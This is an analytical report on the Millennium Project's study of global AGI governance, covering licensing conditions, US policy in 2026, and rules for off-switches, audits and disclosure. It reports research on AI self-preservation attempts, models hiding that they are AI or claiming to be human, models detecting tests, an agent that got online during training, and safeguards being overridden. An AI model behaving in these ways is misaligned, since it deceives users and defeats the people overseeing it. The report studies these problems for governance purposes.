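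The retired OECD official took almost the opposite view, arguing that no existing model of governance was good enough because a single superintelligence with goals opposed to ours could cause extinction. Governments can cope imperfectly with climate change or drug trafficking while some countries break the rules, but there might be no chance to recover from even one violation of the rules on AGI. Even nuclear power plants, airlines and the most secure biological laboratories don't have safety records that meet this standard.

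If regulators can't be nearly perfect, this becomes an argument against building AGI, however good the licence conditions are. The official accepted this, and expected a moratorium of ten to twenty years to be necessary if researchers found that nobody could guarantee safety. As the ability to build superintelligence spread, governments might then have to ban large data centres, then powerful computers, and conceivably destroy nearly all computing capacity. The official admitted that this could bring down modern civilisation unless people had time to adapt.

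Four of the six people who answered question 9, on the risks of governing AGI, worried that somebody powerful would turn the rules to their own advantage, even though they disagreed about how much to regulate. Goertzel worried about large companies, and the Russian academic worried about the leading country, which could quietly design global rules that kept competitors behind. Erwu Liu, an AI researcher at Tongji University in Shanghai, worried about powerful stakeholders in general. The OECD official worried most that someone might seize a strong global regime and use it for other purposes, but thought that a "global surveillance dictatorship is still arguably preferable to extinction".

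### What enforcement would take

Yudong Yang, a researcher at Alibaba, described something close to ordinary product regulation. A regulator would write audit standards, certify the systems that met them, and enforce the standards with inspections, fines and sanctions. An anonymous respondent from the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations wanted to rely on international criminal law and Interpol. Juan Del Ser, of the Spanish research centre Tecnalia, would hold the owner of an AGI responsible in every country where people used it.

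Karl Schroeder, a science fiction author, thought that nobody could control AI through software. He proposed requiring all AI hardware in participating countries to include a chip with unalterable instructions. The chip's goals would become part of the AI's own. Answering a later question, he added that the chip could make the AI explain its thinking in plain language, perhaps every second, and answer further questions. Russell's hardware would control whether a program may start, while Schroeder's would try to influence the AI's goals while it runs. Both schemes fail if a developer can get chips without the restriction, and Schroeder's also depends on the AI reporting its thoughts honestly.

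Goertzel and the OECD official held opposite views on regulation but agreed that strict control would need extreme powers. Goertzel said such control would take a global police state like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because AGI runs on computers that people can connect from anywhere, and fewer computers will be needed as AI improves. He considered this a reason to give up on government control. The official considered extreme powers legitimate, including invading a country and replacing its leaders if nothing less would stop it from endangering everyone. Their disagreement is mainly about how much freedom to give up to reduce the risk of extinction, so more information about chips or audits wouldn't settle it.

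The Millennium Project's press release for the report, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), presents the retired official's position as a general finding. It lists among its "key findings" that effective governance may need extraordinary powers, potentially including military capabilities. Of the seven people who answered the question on enforcement, only the official called for military force.

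The press release also altered a quotation from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In the Phase 1 report, he says that "next token prediction could surpass human intelligence", a claim about training language models to predict text. The release changed this to "the next advance could surpass human intelligence", which makes AGI sound imminent.

### Trials and continuous audits

The respondents gave very different answers when asked how to test ideas for a treaty. The respondent from the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations wanted to follow the Tallinn Manual, for which experts drafted rules on cyber warfare. Experts could draft similar rules for AGI with UN support, and governments could later turn the draft into a treaty. Goertzel suggested a global online voting network that would advise the UN on new AGI issues. Del Ser proposed a group of international laboratories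 that would test advanced AI in isolated environments and report to regulators in a standard format.

The OECD official would test a draft treaty against many scenarios, including one in which a single person or group takes over the new institution. This would take few resources and governments could begin at once, but it can only expose weaknesses that somebody has thought of. Yang warned that the results of trials in one field might not apply to AGI.

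The organisers asked how to deal with the values behind continuous audits, but the respondents mostly answered other questions. Beridze said that a new international organisation should approve the audit system. Goertzel said that continuous auditing was a technical problem but not an extremely hard one, and that his company TrueAGI was already working on it. The Russian academic came closer to an answer by suggesting that independent centres around the world could run existing tests for bias, inaccuracy and sudden shifts in a model's data or output. But these tests show whether a model has changed or made errors, not which goals an AGI ought to have.

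Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, wanted auditors to examine how people use an AI system and to leave research alone. She argued that restricting research could also hold back work on aligning AI with human values. Bengio's proposed power to prohibit development would take effect earlier. Rossi's approach works if the harm comes from what people do with a finished system, but audits would come too late if a system can escape control while its developers are still testing it.

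The report also includes ChatGPT's answers to two later questions, though ChatGPT is not among the 55. One answer describes an audit system that pauses an AGI when it does something unexpected, traces how it made the decision and corrects its behaviour, with a sensible warning that these corrections could accumulate and cause new faults. The other recommends joint research, compulsory disclosure, penalties and public education to prevent an arms race. Human respondents had suggested all of these in some form. A language model trained on public writing about AI is a convenient way to gather common proposals, but its agreement with the experts adds little evidence that they are right.

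### Why they disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of the main danger. Russell, Bengio and the OECD official feared losing control of AI. Goertzel thought that language models could already describe what an ethical person would do, and that the harder problem was getting governments and companies to use AI for good. Supervising a few secure laboratories looks sensible to people who mainly fear losing control of AI, but it also concentrates power, which looks dangerous to people who mainly fear AI's owners. Both dangers may be real, in which case this approach would make AI easier to control while increasing the risk that its owners misuse it.

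The respondents also disagreed about how many people will be able to build AGI. The OECD official said that regulators will need to watch only a few AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers if AGI requires a huge increase in computing power, but will have to police a very large number of developers if clever techniques can produce AGI from models like GPT-4.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted to limit the number of calculations that developers may use to build an AI whose workings they don't understand. Auditors can measure the computing used, but the limit may miss a dangerous system that needs little of it. Gabriel Mukobi, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted governments to track chips and the machines that make them. Both measures would be less effective if AGI needs fewer and fewer computers, as Goertzel predicted.

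The leaders also disagreed about whether people could learn from an early failure. The Chinese technology association's representative wanted companies to try different approaches first, with governments stepping in after misuse had serious consequences. Altman favoured releasing weaker systems gradually, so that society could learn from them before stronger ones arrived. Yang in effect argued against this kind of thinking, warning that AGI could already be in control by the time something terrible happened. Domingos believed the neglected danger was incompetent AI making important decisions badly, and that the remedy was to make it more intelligent. In his view, a licensing system that delayed better AI would prolong the harm.

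In 2023 some of these arguments came up in a debate over a proposed six-month pause in building anything more powerful than GPT-4. Tallinn supported the pause partly as an experiment, because if AI companies refused, that would show that governments needed stronger measures. Gates objected that a pause would stop only the responsible developers and let others overtake them. His objection is strong against a voluntary pause but much weaker against one that governments could enforce on everyone.

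### The 2025 book

In August 2025, De Gruyter published Glenn's book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. The first part presents the views of the 55 leaders, with a chapter for each of the original questions except the one about ranking values. The second part covers the Real-Time Delphi that followed. The rest contains an optimistic scenario for 2050, in which AGI makes a "self-actualization economy" possible, and recommendations that cover managing a UN agency for AGI.

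David Wood, who helped write the 22 questions and conducted some of the interviews, reviewed the book in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (Wood, 2025). He wrote that Glenn had "curated and augmented" the contributions, and that the book contained many contradictory suggestions. The 2023 report is therefore the better guide to what people said at the time. Some positions were also easier than others to turn into survey items that experts could rate. Bengio's call for independent audits, for example, suits that format better than Kelley's opposition to all regulation.

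Wood had also run an online survey alongside the study, Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*. It drew on interim findings from Phase 1, and the organisers planned to feed its results back into the study. By the time the book came out, Wood had changed his mind about the main task. His priority was now to pause work on any new AI that could lead to self-improving AGI until the world could be highly confident that the result would be beneficial. He put the chance of such a pause at about two in three. One person who replied to him online put it at one in a hundred.

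## Who may create AGI, and what must a developer prove to get a licence?

For the second phase of its study, the Millennium Project used the leaders' answers to write 41 possible requirements for governing AGI. A broader group of experts rated each one out of 10 in the Real-Time Delphi of late 2023. The percentage given for each requirement is the share of its ratings that were 9 or 10.

### Two levels of permission

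Many of the requirements assume the study's two-level design for nonmilitary AGI, in which a national authority licenses the developer and a UN agency certifies the country's licensing procedure. Without the UN level, a developer could seek a licence in the country with the weakest rules, as shipowners do with flags of convenience.

One participant compared AGI licensing with civil aviation, in which each country has its own licences, inspections and penalties, and the UN coordinates them. Authorities test pilots at least once a year, approve aircraft parts only after testing, and license mechanics. Another participant thought only the pharmaceutical industry had a model that worked. A drug company must test its product's effects and report the results before selling it. Licensing agencies then monitor the drug in use and can revoke the licence, while the World Health Organization monitors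 the overall situation.

In both industries the manufacturer has to show that its product is safe, and inspectors know roughly what to look for, but AGI has no equivalent of a clinical trial. One participant thought no global model could work until AGI was a mature technology with known dangers. Until then, the participant thought, people could at best track its progress and attempt some kind of certification.

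It isn't entirely clear whether the UN agency would certify countries' licensing procedures or individual licences. Most of the survey's wording refers to national procedures, but one requirement mentions "UN certification of a national license". To certify procedures, the agency would have to review fewer than 200 countries from time to time. It would need many more staff and much more trust from governments to certify licences, because it would then have a say over every civilian AGI in the world. None of the 41 requirements covers what happens if the agency refuses to certify a country, including whether that country's licences would still be valid.

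The requirements also contain no rule about who may apply. A start-up, a university or a government ministry could build an AGI if it met the conditions, whatever its size, owners or nationality. Two proposals would change who may build one, by pooling powerful chips in supervised centres or by leaving AGI without an owner, but participants rated those separately as models of global governance.

### One developer's application

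Suppose a Canadian company wants to build an AGI and sell access to it. The Millennium Project ranked the licence conditions by rating and didn't say in what order they should be met, but some would have to be met before others.

The first two depend more on Canada than on the company. Canada would have to comply with a UN convention on AGI (57%), which doesn't exist, so the company can't yet know what it would require. Canada would also have to clarify its law on liability for what an AGI does (40%). The participant who favoured the pharmaceutical model wanted licence conditions to specify how producers and users share responsibility, including for damage to third parties.

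Next, the company would have to secure its premises and computer systems and vet its staff (59%). One participant worried that criminals might bribe or threaten the people operating an AGI, and wanted these operators to have protection for their families, guaranteed jobs and pay high enough to make bribery pointless. The security condition is probably the easiest to apply because inspectors already know how to check firewalls and vet employees.

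An auditor would then examine the training material (49%), both to avoid biases and to "inculcate shared human values". The auditor can try to find and remove biased material, but adding shared values requires someone to decide which values people share.

The central condition is that the company must prove its system safe in an initial audit (57%). Three other conditions would presumably be part of the same audit or follow soon after:

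- The company proves that the AGI will shut down automatically if it breaks its rules (65%). An inspector could test this by making the system break a rule, although a successful test would show only that the shutdown works for that kind of violation.
- It demonstrates how it prevents people from creating and using deepfakes and disinformation (52%). One participant pointed out that film-makers have legitimate uses for deepfakes and preferred labels to prevention. Another objected that the problem belongs to AI as a whole. Narrow systems can already make deepfakes, so a condition in AGI licences would leave most of them untouched.
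- It proves that the AGI is aligned with agreed international values and standards (50%), such as those of UNESCO, the OECD and the engineering body IEEE.

Finally, humans would have to supervise any self-improvement or self-replication by the AGI (41%). This is the condition most specific to AGI as the study defines it, yet it has one of the lowest ratings. The wording may partly explain this. One participant wanted to separate self-improvement, an important part of AGI, from self-replication. Another wanted to keep an AGI where it couldn't modify its own code and could only suggest improvements for human developers to consider for the next release. Someone who wanted a complete ban might well have rated supervision low, as might someone who wanted no restriction.

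The company's application also has a timing problem that the survey doesn't address. The company can't test an automatic shutdown, the most popular condition, until it has built its AGI. It therefore couldn't supply the proof in time if it needed the licence to develop the AGI. If it needed the licence only to sell the AGI, these conditions wouldn't stop the unlicensed system from causing harm during testing. Separate licences for training and release would solve this, but participants had no such option to rate.

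### What the 39% for licensing means

Only 39% of respondents gave national licensing itself a top rating, well below the share for most of the conditions for getting a licence. This figure doesn't show whether experts want strict standards without licences.

The main reason is that the 39% figure counts only ratings of 9 and 10, so it omits everyone who gave an 8. If the scale ran from 1 to 10, the average rating could be anywhere from about 4.1 to 8.8. The low end would mean that most of the other respondents considered licensing worthless, and the high end that nearly everyone supported it. Comments on other requirements show that some respondents liked an idea but gave it a 7 or 8 because they doubted it could be carried out. One participant gave a 7 to putting UN governance software inside every AGI, calling it a good idea but unrealistic. In another comment, a participant attributed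 two 8s to doubts about whether the UN could carry out the proposals.

The question was also confusing. It asked which design concepts to include in a UN agency that certifies national licensing, then offered national licensing as one of them. A supporter of licensing could reasonably have considered the item redundant. The item also included the words "trust label" in brackets. A label shows customers that a product has passed a check and is usually voluntary, whereas a licence is compulsory. A respondent who wanted compulsory licences might therefore have marked the item down because of those words. The same words attracted one participant, who wanted something like a label, an international mark that investors, company boards and governments would insist on.

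The higher ratings for the conditions don't show support for licensing itself. Someone can want every AGI to have a working shutdown mechanism and still prefer to get it through liability law, technical standards or purchasing rules. One participant took roughly this position, arguing that nobody could enforce licensing in general, but that liability laws were necessary because there would be so little prevention beforehand.

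The Millennium Project's summary reports that most participants recognised the threat from unregulated AGI and the resulting need for some form of global governance, with national enforcement and licensing requirements. This may be a fair reading of the comments, but the 39% figure is not enough to confirm it. A clearer survey would ask directly whether developers should need a government's permission.

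### Can a developer prove that an AGI is safe?

One participant considered proof of safety essential but thought "safety" was too vague at present, and proposed starting with red lines. These are limits on obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as an AI copying itself or advising terrorists on designing a biological weapon. Developers would have to supply formal proof that their systems complied.

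This makes the regulator's task smaller, because governments that can't agree on a general definition of safety may still agree on a few prohibitions. Proof is still difficult, though. Testers can show that a model gives advice on biological weapons by getting it to do so once, but no number of failed attempts shows that it never would. Another participant thought that provable AGI "seems like a fantasy". Even an apparently obvious red line such as self-replication needs negotiation, because the survey's own requirement would allow it under human supervision.

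Alignment is harder to prove than compliance with a red line. One participant observed that people can't even prove they are aligned with each other. Another used enactivism, a theory that explains thinking through an organism's interaction with its surroundings, to argue that an outsider can't determine what an idea means inside any mind, natural or artificial. On this view, software that inspects an AGI's thoughts makes no sense, but people can still monitor what it does and question it about its actions. A licence could therefore require tests of behaviour but not proof of alignment. However, an AGI might behave well during the tests and differently afterwards.

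Participants also disagreed about which values to require. One noted that international agencies base their values on collaboration and the equality of sovereign states, and wondered how an AGI could align with these principles. The participant suggested safety, inclusion and autonomy instead. These values are simpler to state, but they are about as hard to measure.

The objection to auditing the training material is mostly about scale. Datasets may contain trillions of tokens, the fragments of text from which language models learn, and one participant thought that auditing them would be nearly impossible. Releasing them, even in confidence, might also expose trade secrets and create security holes. Another participant noted that experts count 150 or more cognitive biases and haven't agreed on which material is damaging. Narrow AI could help with the volume, and a participant elsewhere in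 the survey recommended "heavy use of AI to regulate AI", but auditors would still need to know what to look for. The participant who worried about scale made a better suggestion, which was to have inspectors check the system's output instead.

Most of these objections are about the word "proof". A regulator who insisted on strict proof would probably never grant a licence, which would amount to a ban on AGI. Some Phase 1 leaders would have accepted a ban, but the survey participants were rating conditions for a licence. If regulators accept good test results instead, they can grant licences but have to expect mistakes, so much of the protection depends on checks after release. The pharmaceutical model already works this way, because a drug can pass its trials and still have a rare side effect.

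### Developers who never apply

Licence conditions, however well designed, don't constrain developers who ignore them. One participant argued that compulsory registration "just leads to clandestine systems", and proposed rewarding disclosure instead, by giving developers who volunteered for monitoring early access to the most advanced chips and to research. The participant wanted this to start soon, before better algorithms reduced the need for such chips and for large data centres.

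The offer would appeal most to developers who can't get enough chips on their own. It would attract few rich companies with secure supplies, and nobody who was hiding a project for reasons other than cost. But governments could use even a temporary scheme to learn who is building what, which they need to know before they can enforce a compulsory licence.

The alternative is to punish developers who break the rules. In the survey, 38% gave a top rating to the power to intercept chip deliveries and regulate electricity use for serious repeat offenders. One participant said that restricting chips fuels a black market, and another that the UN lacks such powers and would need a major expansion of international policing to get them. Leaving enforcement to national authorities would avoid the need for new UN powers, at least in countries willing to act against their own companies.

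Another participant suggested making trade blocs and military alliances responsible because they have more influence than individual countries over commercial and military research. A trade bloc could refuse to buy from unlicensed developers, which would matter to any company that wanted customers there but much less to an army.

The exemption for military systems is the most serious weakness in the design. One participant expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research and spread from there, which would make a UN agency ineffective. Another saw a contradiction in licensing only nonmilitary AGI while trying to prevent an arms race. The ratings contain the same contradiction, since 66% gave a 9 or 10 to the ability to address and deter dangerous AGI arms races, but an agency without authority over military systems would have little means of deterring one.

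One reply was to set up a parallel programme through the UN Security Council, with voluntary agreements to reduce tension and prevent escalation. The programme would at least bring military AI into the discussion, but the United States and China are competing to build the most advanced AI, and both can veto the Council's decisions.

The exemption also depends on officials being able to tell civilian systems from military ones. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the US government has sought unrestricted use of commercial AI for warfare and all other "lawful government purposes". If a developer sold the same model to a hospital and an army, it is unclear under the survey's design whether the developer would need a licence for the whole system, for only the hospital's version, or no licence at all.

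### What American law required by late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the United States, which makes it an important test of how far governments have moved towards licensing. As of early December 2026, no US statute required a developer to get a licence or prior approval before releasing its most capable models. But the federal government had blocked access to two such models for part of June and influenced the release of a third.

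The US government's formal policy is an executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyber operations. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models.

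That clause covers only one section of the order, so officials keep their powers under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to HSF Kramer, the department cited reports that users could override Fable's safeguards and use it to create cyber threats, and it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to give access only to US citizens, so it disabled both models worldwide. The government let a few vetted users return to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. HSF Kramer notes that the government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models before.

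OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same month, starting with a limited preview at the government's request. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026), Adam Conner argues that these events and the voluntary framework together amount to a licensing system in practice. The Center is an advocacy group and the article is openly hostile to President Trump, but HSF Kramer also questions how voluntary the review can be when export controls may follow. Conner's argument is convincing about the pressure on companies, because one that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product in 90 minutes has a strong reason to ask for approval.

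This is still very different from the system in the survey, where developers would know what they had to prove. The administration finalised its framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text had not been released. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models it covered. One survey participant had wanted governance to be "first and foremost" transparent in its application. Conner proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

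State laws are public but require much less. California's law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations (100 trillion trillion), and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. New York has the same computing threshold and also requires a report by release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only use or build on other developers' models are exempt. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with such laws, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

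These laws passed partly because they require so little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest bills that mirrored what companies already did had become law. A compulsory licence like the one in the survey would be stricter than any of the laws that passed.

Independent audits are making faster progress through voluntary agreements. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment in September that covers audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. This resembles the survey's initial audit,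 except that the companies choose the auditors and a bad result doesn't prevent a release. It also leaves open one survey participant's question about which organisation could be a truly impartial judge.

Two proposals in Congress come closer to licensing. A draft from Senate negotiators would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Ban Superintelligence Act goes further. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and have complete access to developers' data centres and computer systems, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The department's head could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology progressed,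 and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Neither proposal was law in early December.

| | Survey design | Federal review | California and New York laws | Ban Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Operating, formally voluntary | Enacted | Bill |
| Covers | Nonmilitary AGI | Models above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | AI that the department's head defines as "advanced" |
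| What the developer does | Proves safety, alignment and other conditions | May give access for up to 30 days | Publishes a transparency report | Gets a permit and opens its facilities |
| When | Before the licence | Before release to other trusted partners | At or before release | Before working on advanced AI |

The bill avoids the survey's timing problem by requiring developers to get permission before they start. But it would do this by giving one official enormous discretion, and several participants had already asked who would regulate the regulators. The state laws are more predictable because a developer can tell whether they apply by counting its calculations, but the count doesn't show whether a model can rewrite its own code.

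The American measures also give the armed forces a very different role. In the survey's design, military systems need no licence and civilian officials inspect everyone else, whereas under the executive order the head of the National Security Agency, a military agency, decides which civilian models deserve special attention. The order also has no second level, so no international body checks whether the American procedure is good enough.

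## What rules and checks should apply once an AGI is in use?

More than half of the 41 requirements in the Real-Time Delphi apply to AGIs already in use, because an AGI that edits its own code can change after it gets a licence. The table groups the main requirements by function and shows the share of participants who gave each one the top rating in the Millennium Project's results.

| Function | Rule or check | Top-rating share |
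|---|---|---|
| Stopping | An AGI can't disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| | Humans and an automatic mechanism can turn it off if it breaks operating rules | 70% |
| | It can't turn its own power switch, or another AGI's, on or off | 66% |
| | Built-in audit software pauses it after an unexpected or undesired act | 55% |
| Honesty | It identifies as AI, never as a person | 74% |
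| | It doesn't use subliminal or psychological techniques to manipulate people | 68% |
| | It doesn't modify historical data or records | 66% |
| | It specifies that its output comes from an AGI | 60% |
| Security | It doesn't let unauthorised people or machines operate or change it | 73% |
| Judgement | It respects Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60% |
| | It has criteria for when to act alone and when to ask a human | 52% |
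| | People can determine from its output why it requests an action | 41% |
| Early warning | Someone monitors for signs of emerging superintelligence | 59% |
| Inspection | Unscheduled inspections and tests by authorised third parties | 47% |
| | Continuous audit as part of national licensing | 44% |
| | Random access to code for the UN agency | 40% |
| | An independent system that continually monitors compliance | 38% |
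| | User logs that work like a flight recorder | 33% |
| | UN governance software in every AGI, updated like anti-virus software | 33% |
| | Embedded software for real-time audit, connected to government systems | 29% |

Six of these rules are simple prohibitions on disabling off-switches, operating power switches, posing as a person, manipulating people, altering records and letting in unauthorised users. The share of top ratings averaged 70% for these prohibitions and 38% for the seven kinds of inspection. Wording accounts for some of the differences between items. For example, labelling output as AGI-generated scored 14 points lower than identifying as AI, although the two rules are nearly the same. But the gap between prohibitions and inspections is 32 points, more than twice as large.

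### Stopping an AGI

The most popular of the 41 requirements protects the off-switch from the AGI itself. A system working towards a goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't reach the goal otherwise. Researchers have seen attempts at self-preservation in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

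Respondents also wanted two ways to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, one manual and one automatic (70%). A person can take the circumstances into account but has to notice the problem first, while an automatic switch is faster but responds only to violations its designers defined. Both depend on knowing where the AGI is running, since switching off one data centre doesn't stop a copy in another.

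Read strictly, the rule that an AGI can't operate its own power switch (66%) forbids it to turn itself off when it detects a fault, so automatic shutdown would require a separate device or program. In its summary of recommendations, the Millennium Project added the exception "without some predetermined procedure", which is sensible, but respondents never rated it.

Several participants worried about what would happen to people who depend on an AGI if it stopped. If it is running hospital ventilators or balancing a power grid, a sudden shutdown could kill people. One participant suggested switching off individual modules instead of the whole system. For example, a hospital's AGI might lose its internet connection and its authority to change prescriptions but keep running the ventilators.

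This works only if the dangerous function can be separated from the vital one. It might work for the AGI that Ben Goertzel described in the Phase 1 report, which would combine a language model with a reasoning system and other components. A single large neural network is harder to divide, although its operators can still withdraw its access to particular tools. If the fault lies in the system's goals, leaving any part of it running is risky, so the hospital would also need a way to run the ventilators without it.

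The participant who proposed modules also warned that someone could trigger the off-switch by mistake or attack the system through it. Requiring two people to confirm a shutdown would reduce both risks, but it would slow the response to a real emergency.

OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that had reached the internet during training, according to a September report (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which excludes the time it takes to notice that something is wrong. The system covers OpenAI's own research computers, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly the company could stop a product that thousands of customers are using.

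Control Room also stops the models' output if Control Room itself fails. This is a good default for research jobs, which can usually wait. In a hospital, such a failure would cause the sudden shutdown that the participants feared.

Software that pauses an AGI after an unexpected act (55%) might catch some problems before anyone needs the off-switch. It would check for actions the designers hadn't anticipated in the AGI's utility function, the score the system tries to maximise. People would then work out what had gone wrong. In Phase 1, Juan Del Ser proposed that an independent institution confirm that the owner had corrected the fault.

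The wording of this item closely follows an answer ChatGPT gave in Phase 1, including the phrase "why and how" in reference to determining the cause of an AGI's failure. The same answer included the idea of criteria for when an AGI should check with humans. The organisers may have taken both ideas from ChatGPT or included them in their question to it.

Pausing could help because AI agents that act by themselves leave people less time to step in before a failure causes harm, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. But designers would have to define in advance what counts as unexpected. The study defines AGI partly by its novel strategies, so software that paused it at every surprise would interrupt it when it was most useful. Two of the AGI developers in Phase 1 also rejected the utility-function design that the item assumes. David Kelley said his systems had no utility function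 and could change their goals as they went along. Goertzel thought an AGI built to maximise a utility function would probably kill everyone.

### Honesty and unauthorised changes

Today's models often fail to identify themselves as AI (74%), though this looks like the easiest rule to follow. For *RealityTest*, researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, collected 3,152 questions from people in 49 countries who had to imagine that they were unsure whether they were talking to a machine. The researchers then put these questions to 17 text models and six speech models in realistic scenarios. In reply to direct questions, text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and speech models between 10% and 57%. Only 31% of people asked directly.

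In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models. All of them concealed that they were AI when the operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human without being told to if the task rewarded it. A disclosure rule for AGI would therefore have to bind the businesses that deploy a system as well as its developer. Developers can still do a lot, since AISI found that GPT-4o disclosed its identity in 13% of interactions and the later GPT-5.1 in 86%. The EU and California already have disclosure laws, so the main gap is enforcement.

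The ban on manipulation (68%) is harder to define. One participant asked how people would know they were being persuaded subliminally, and suggested keeping psychology out of the training material. Another said that promoting healthy behaviour is also manipulation, and a third wanted a wider ban that would cover arranging situations to limit people's choices. The Millennium Project's summary makes an exception for mutual consent, as in a weight-loss programme, but regulators would still have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

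The ban on modifying historical records (66%) attracted almost no discussion. Taken literally, it would stop an AGI from correcting a misspelt name in a patient's file. The ban is presumably meant to prevent an AGI from falsifying evidence or hiding its own mistakes. A database that keeps the original entry beside every correction would achieve that without the ban.

Keeping out unauthorised people and machines (73%) requires someone to decide who may change the AGI, and it is difficult to decide whether the AGI may change its own code. The rule doesn't restrain an AGI that has this permission, but without it the AGI loses one of the abilities that make it an AGI under the study's definition. Humans could approve each change as a compromise, but human supervision of self-improvement was one of the lower-rated licence conditions.

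### Asimov's laws and asking a human

In the survey, 60% of respondents gave a top rating to the rule that an AGI should respect the three laws of robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human or, by doing nothing, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey humans unless this would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless this would break either of the first two.

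One participant objected that the laws are a plot device and that Asimov himself repeatedly made fun of their contradictions. Respondents may only have wanted to endorse the laws' order of priorities, which reasonably puts human safety first and the machine's survival last. But as working rules, the laws conflict with the survey's most popular requirement, the off-switch rule, which forbids an AGI to prevent human intervention. If a doctor ordered a hospital's AGI to shut down and the AGI expected patients to die without it, the first law would require it to refuse.

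Criteria for when an AGI must ask a human (52%) would settle some of these cases in advance. A hospital might let its AGI reorder supplies but require a doctor's approval before it changes a patient's medication. One participant called the idea admirable but almost impossible to apply at scale to every contingency. Regulators could make it more manageable by focusing on actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse. Another participant similarly wanted governance in general to be stricter in the parts of society that AGI could damage most.

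In the version that respondents rated, the AGI applies the criteria, so it might misjudge a situation and fail to ask. The person it asks also needs to understand the request. A doctor who didn't know why an AGI was requesting an action and what it had assumed could do little more than approve whatever it proposed, yet only 41% of respondents gave a top rating to being able to determine these things.

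### Inspections, audits and logs

In unscheduled inspections (47%), authorised outsiders would test whether an AGI still met the terms of its licence. One participant noted that spot checks are part of aviation regulations. Even if the company doesn't know that inspectors are coming, the model may detect that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends giving outside testers secure access so that they can detect and counteract this.

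In a continuous audit (44%), software would check the AGI all the time. A supporter compared it to the governor that stops an engine from running out of control. One participant gave it only an average score and asked which organisation could be an impartial judge. Irakli Beridze's answer in Phase 1 was a new international organisation, but companies and governments would have to trust it.

Audit software that would sit inside every AGI and connect it to national governance systems received the lowest rating (29%). One participant thought real-time monitoring might be possible in totalitarian countries but would be very difficult in democratic ones. Another wanted embedded software to be voluntary because it does little about developers who ignore the law.

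Software embedded in every AGI would also be a security risk. Anyone who gained control of it might be able to interfere with every AGI at once, and a faulty update could disable them all. The UN software (33%) has the same weakness. Independent reviews would help, as would using different software in different countries, although the results would then be harder to compare. A supporter of embedded audits might fairly reply that hospitals and banks accept a similar risk when they give security software extensive access to their systems, because having no protection would be worse.

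Random access to code (40%) would let the UN agency review an AGI's ethics while protecting the developer's intellectual property. One participant expected some countries to refuse the UN access, and proposed giving it to national agencies that would report to the UN. A bigger problem is that an AGI's ethics may not be visible in its code. The behaviour of current models depends mostly on billions of numbers learned in training, which an inspector can't read like ordinary instructions.

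The independent monitoring system (38%) is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The comparison is odd because the IPCC assesses climate research and doesn't check whether anyone is obeying rules. Another participant suggested that such a body supply information to the agency in charge, which is a more natural role.

Flight-recorder logs (33%) would let investigators reconstruct a decision and the factors behind it. A supporter pointed out that the causes of plane crashes were much harder to determine before aircraft carried recorders, and also expected logs to help identify intrusions into an AGI. The objection is that the logs are an "open door for privacy violations". Unlike a cockpit recorder, which captures a few professionals at work, an AGI's log could contain a patient's medical history or a company's plans.

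A law on AGI logs could follow aviation, where investigators normally use a flight recorder only after an accident or serious incident. The logs would stay encrypted with the user, investigators could open them only after an incident, and they would have to be deleted after a fixed period. This would protect privacy much better than sending everything to a regulator, but it wouldn't help prevent the first accident. One participant also thought the duty to keep logs would be nearly impossible to enforce unless people used the AGI in a public setting.

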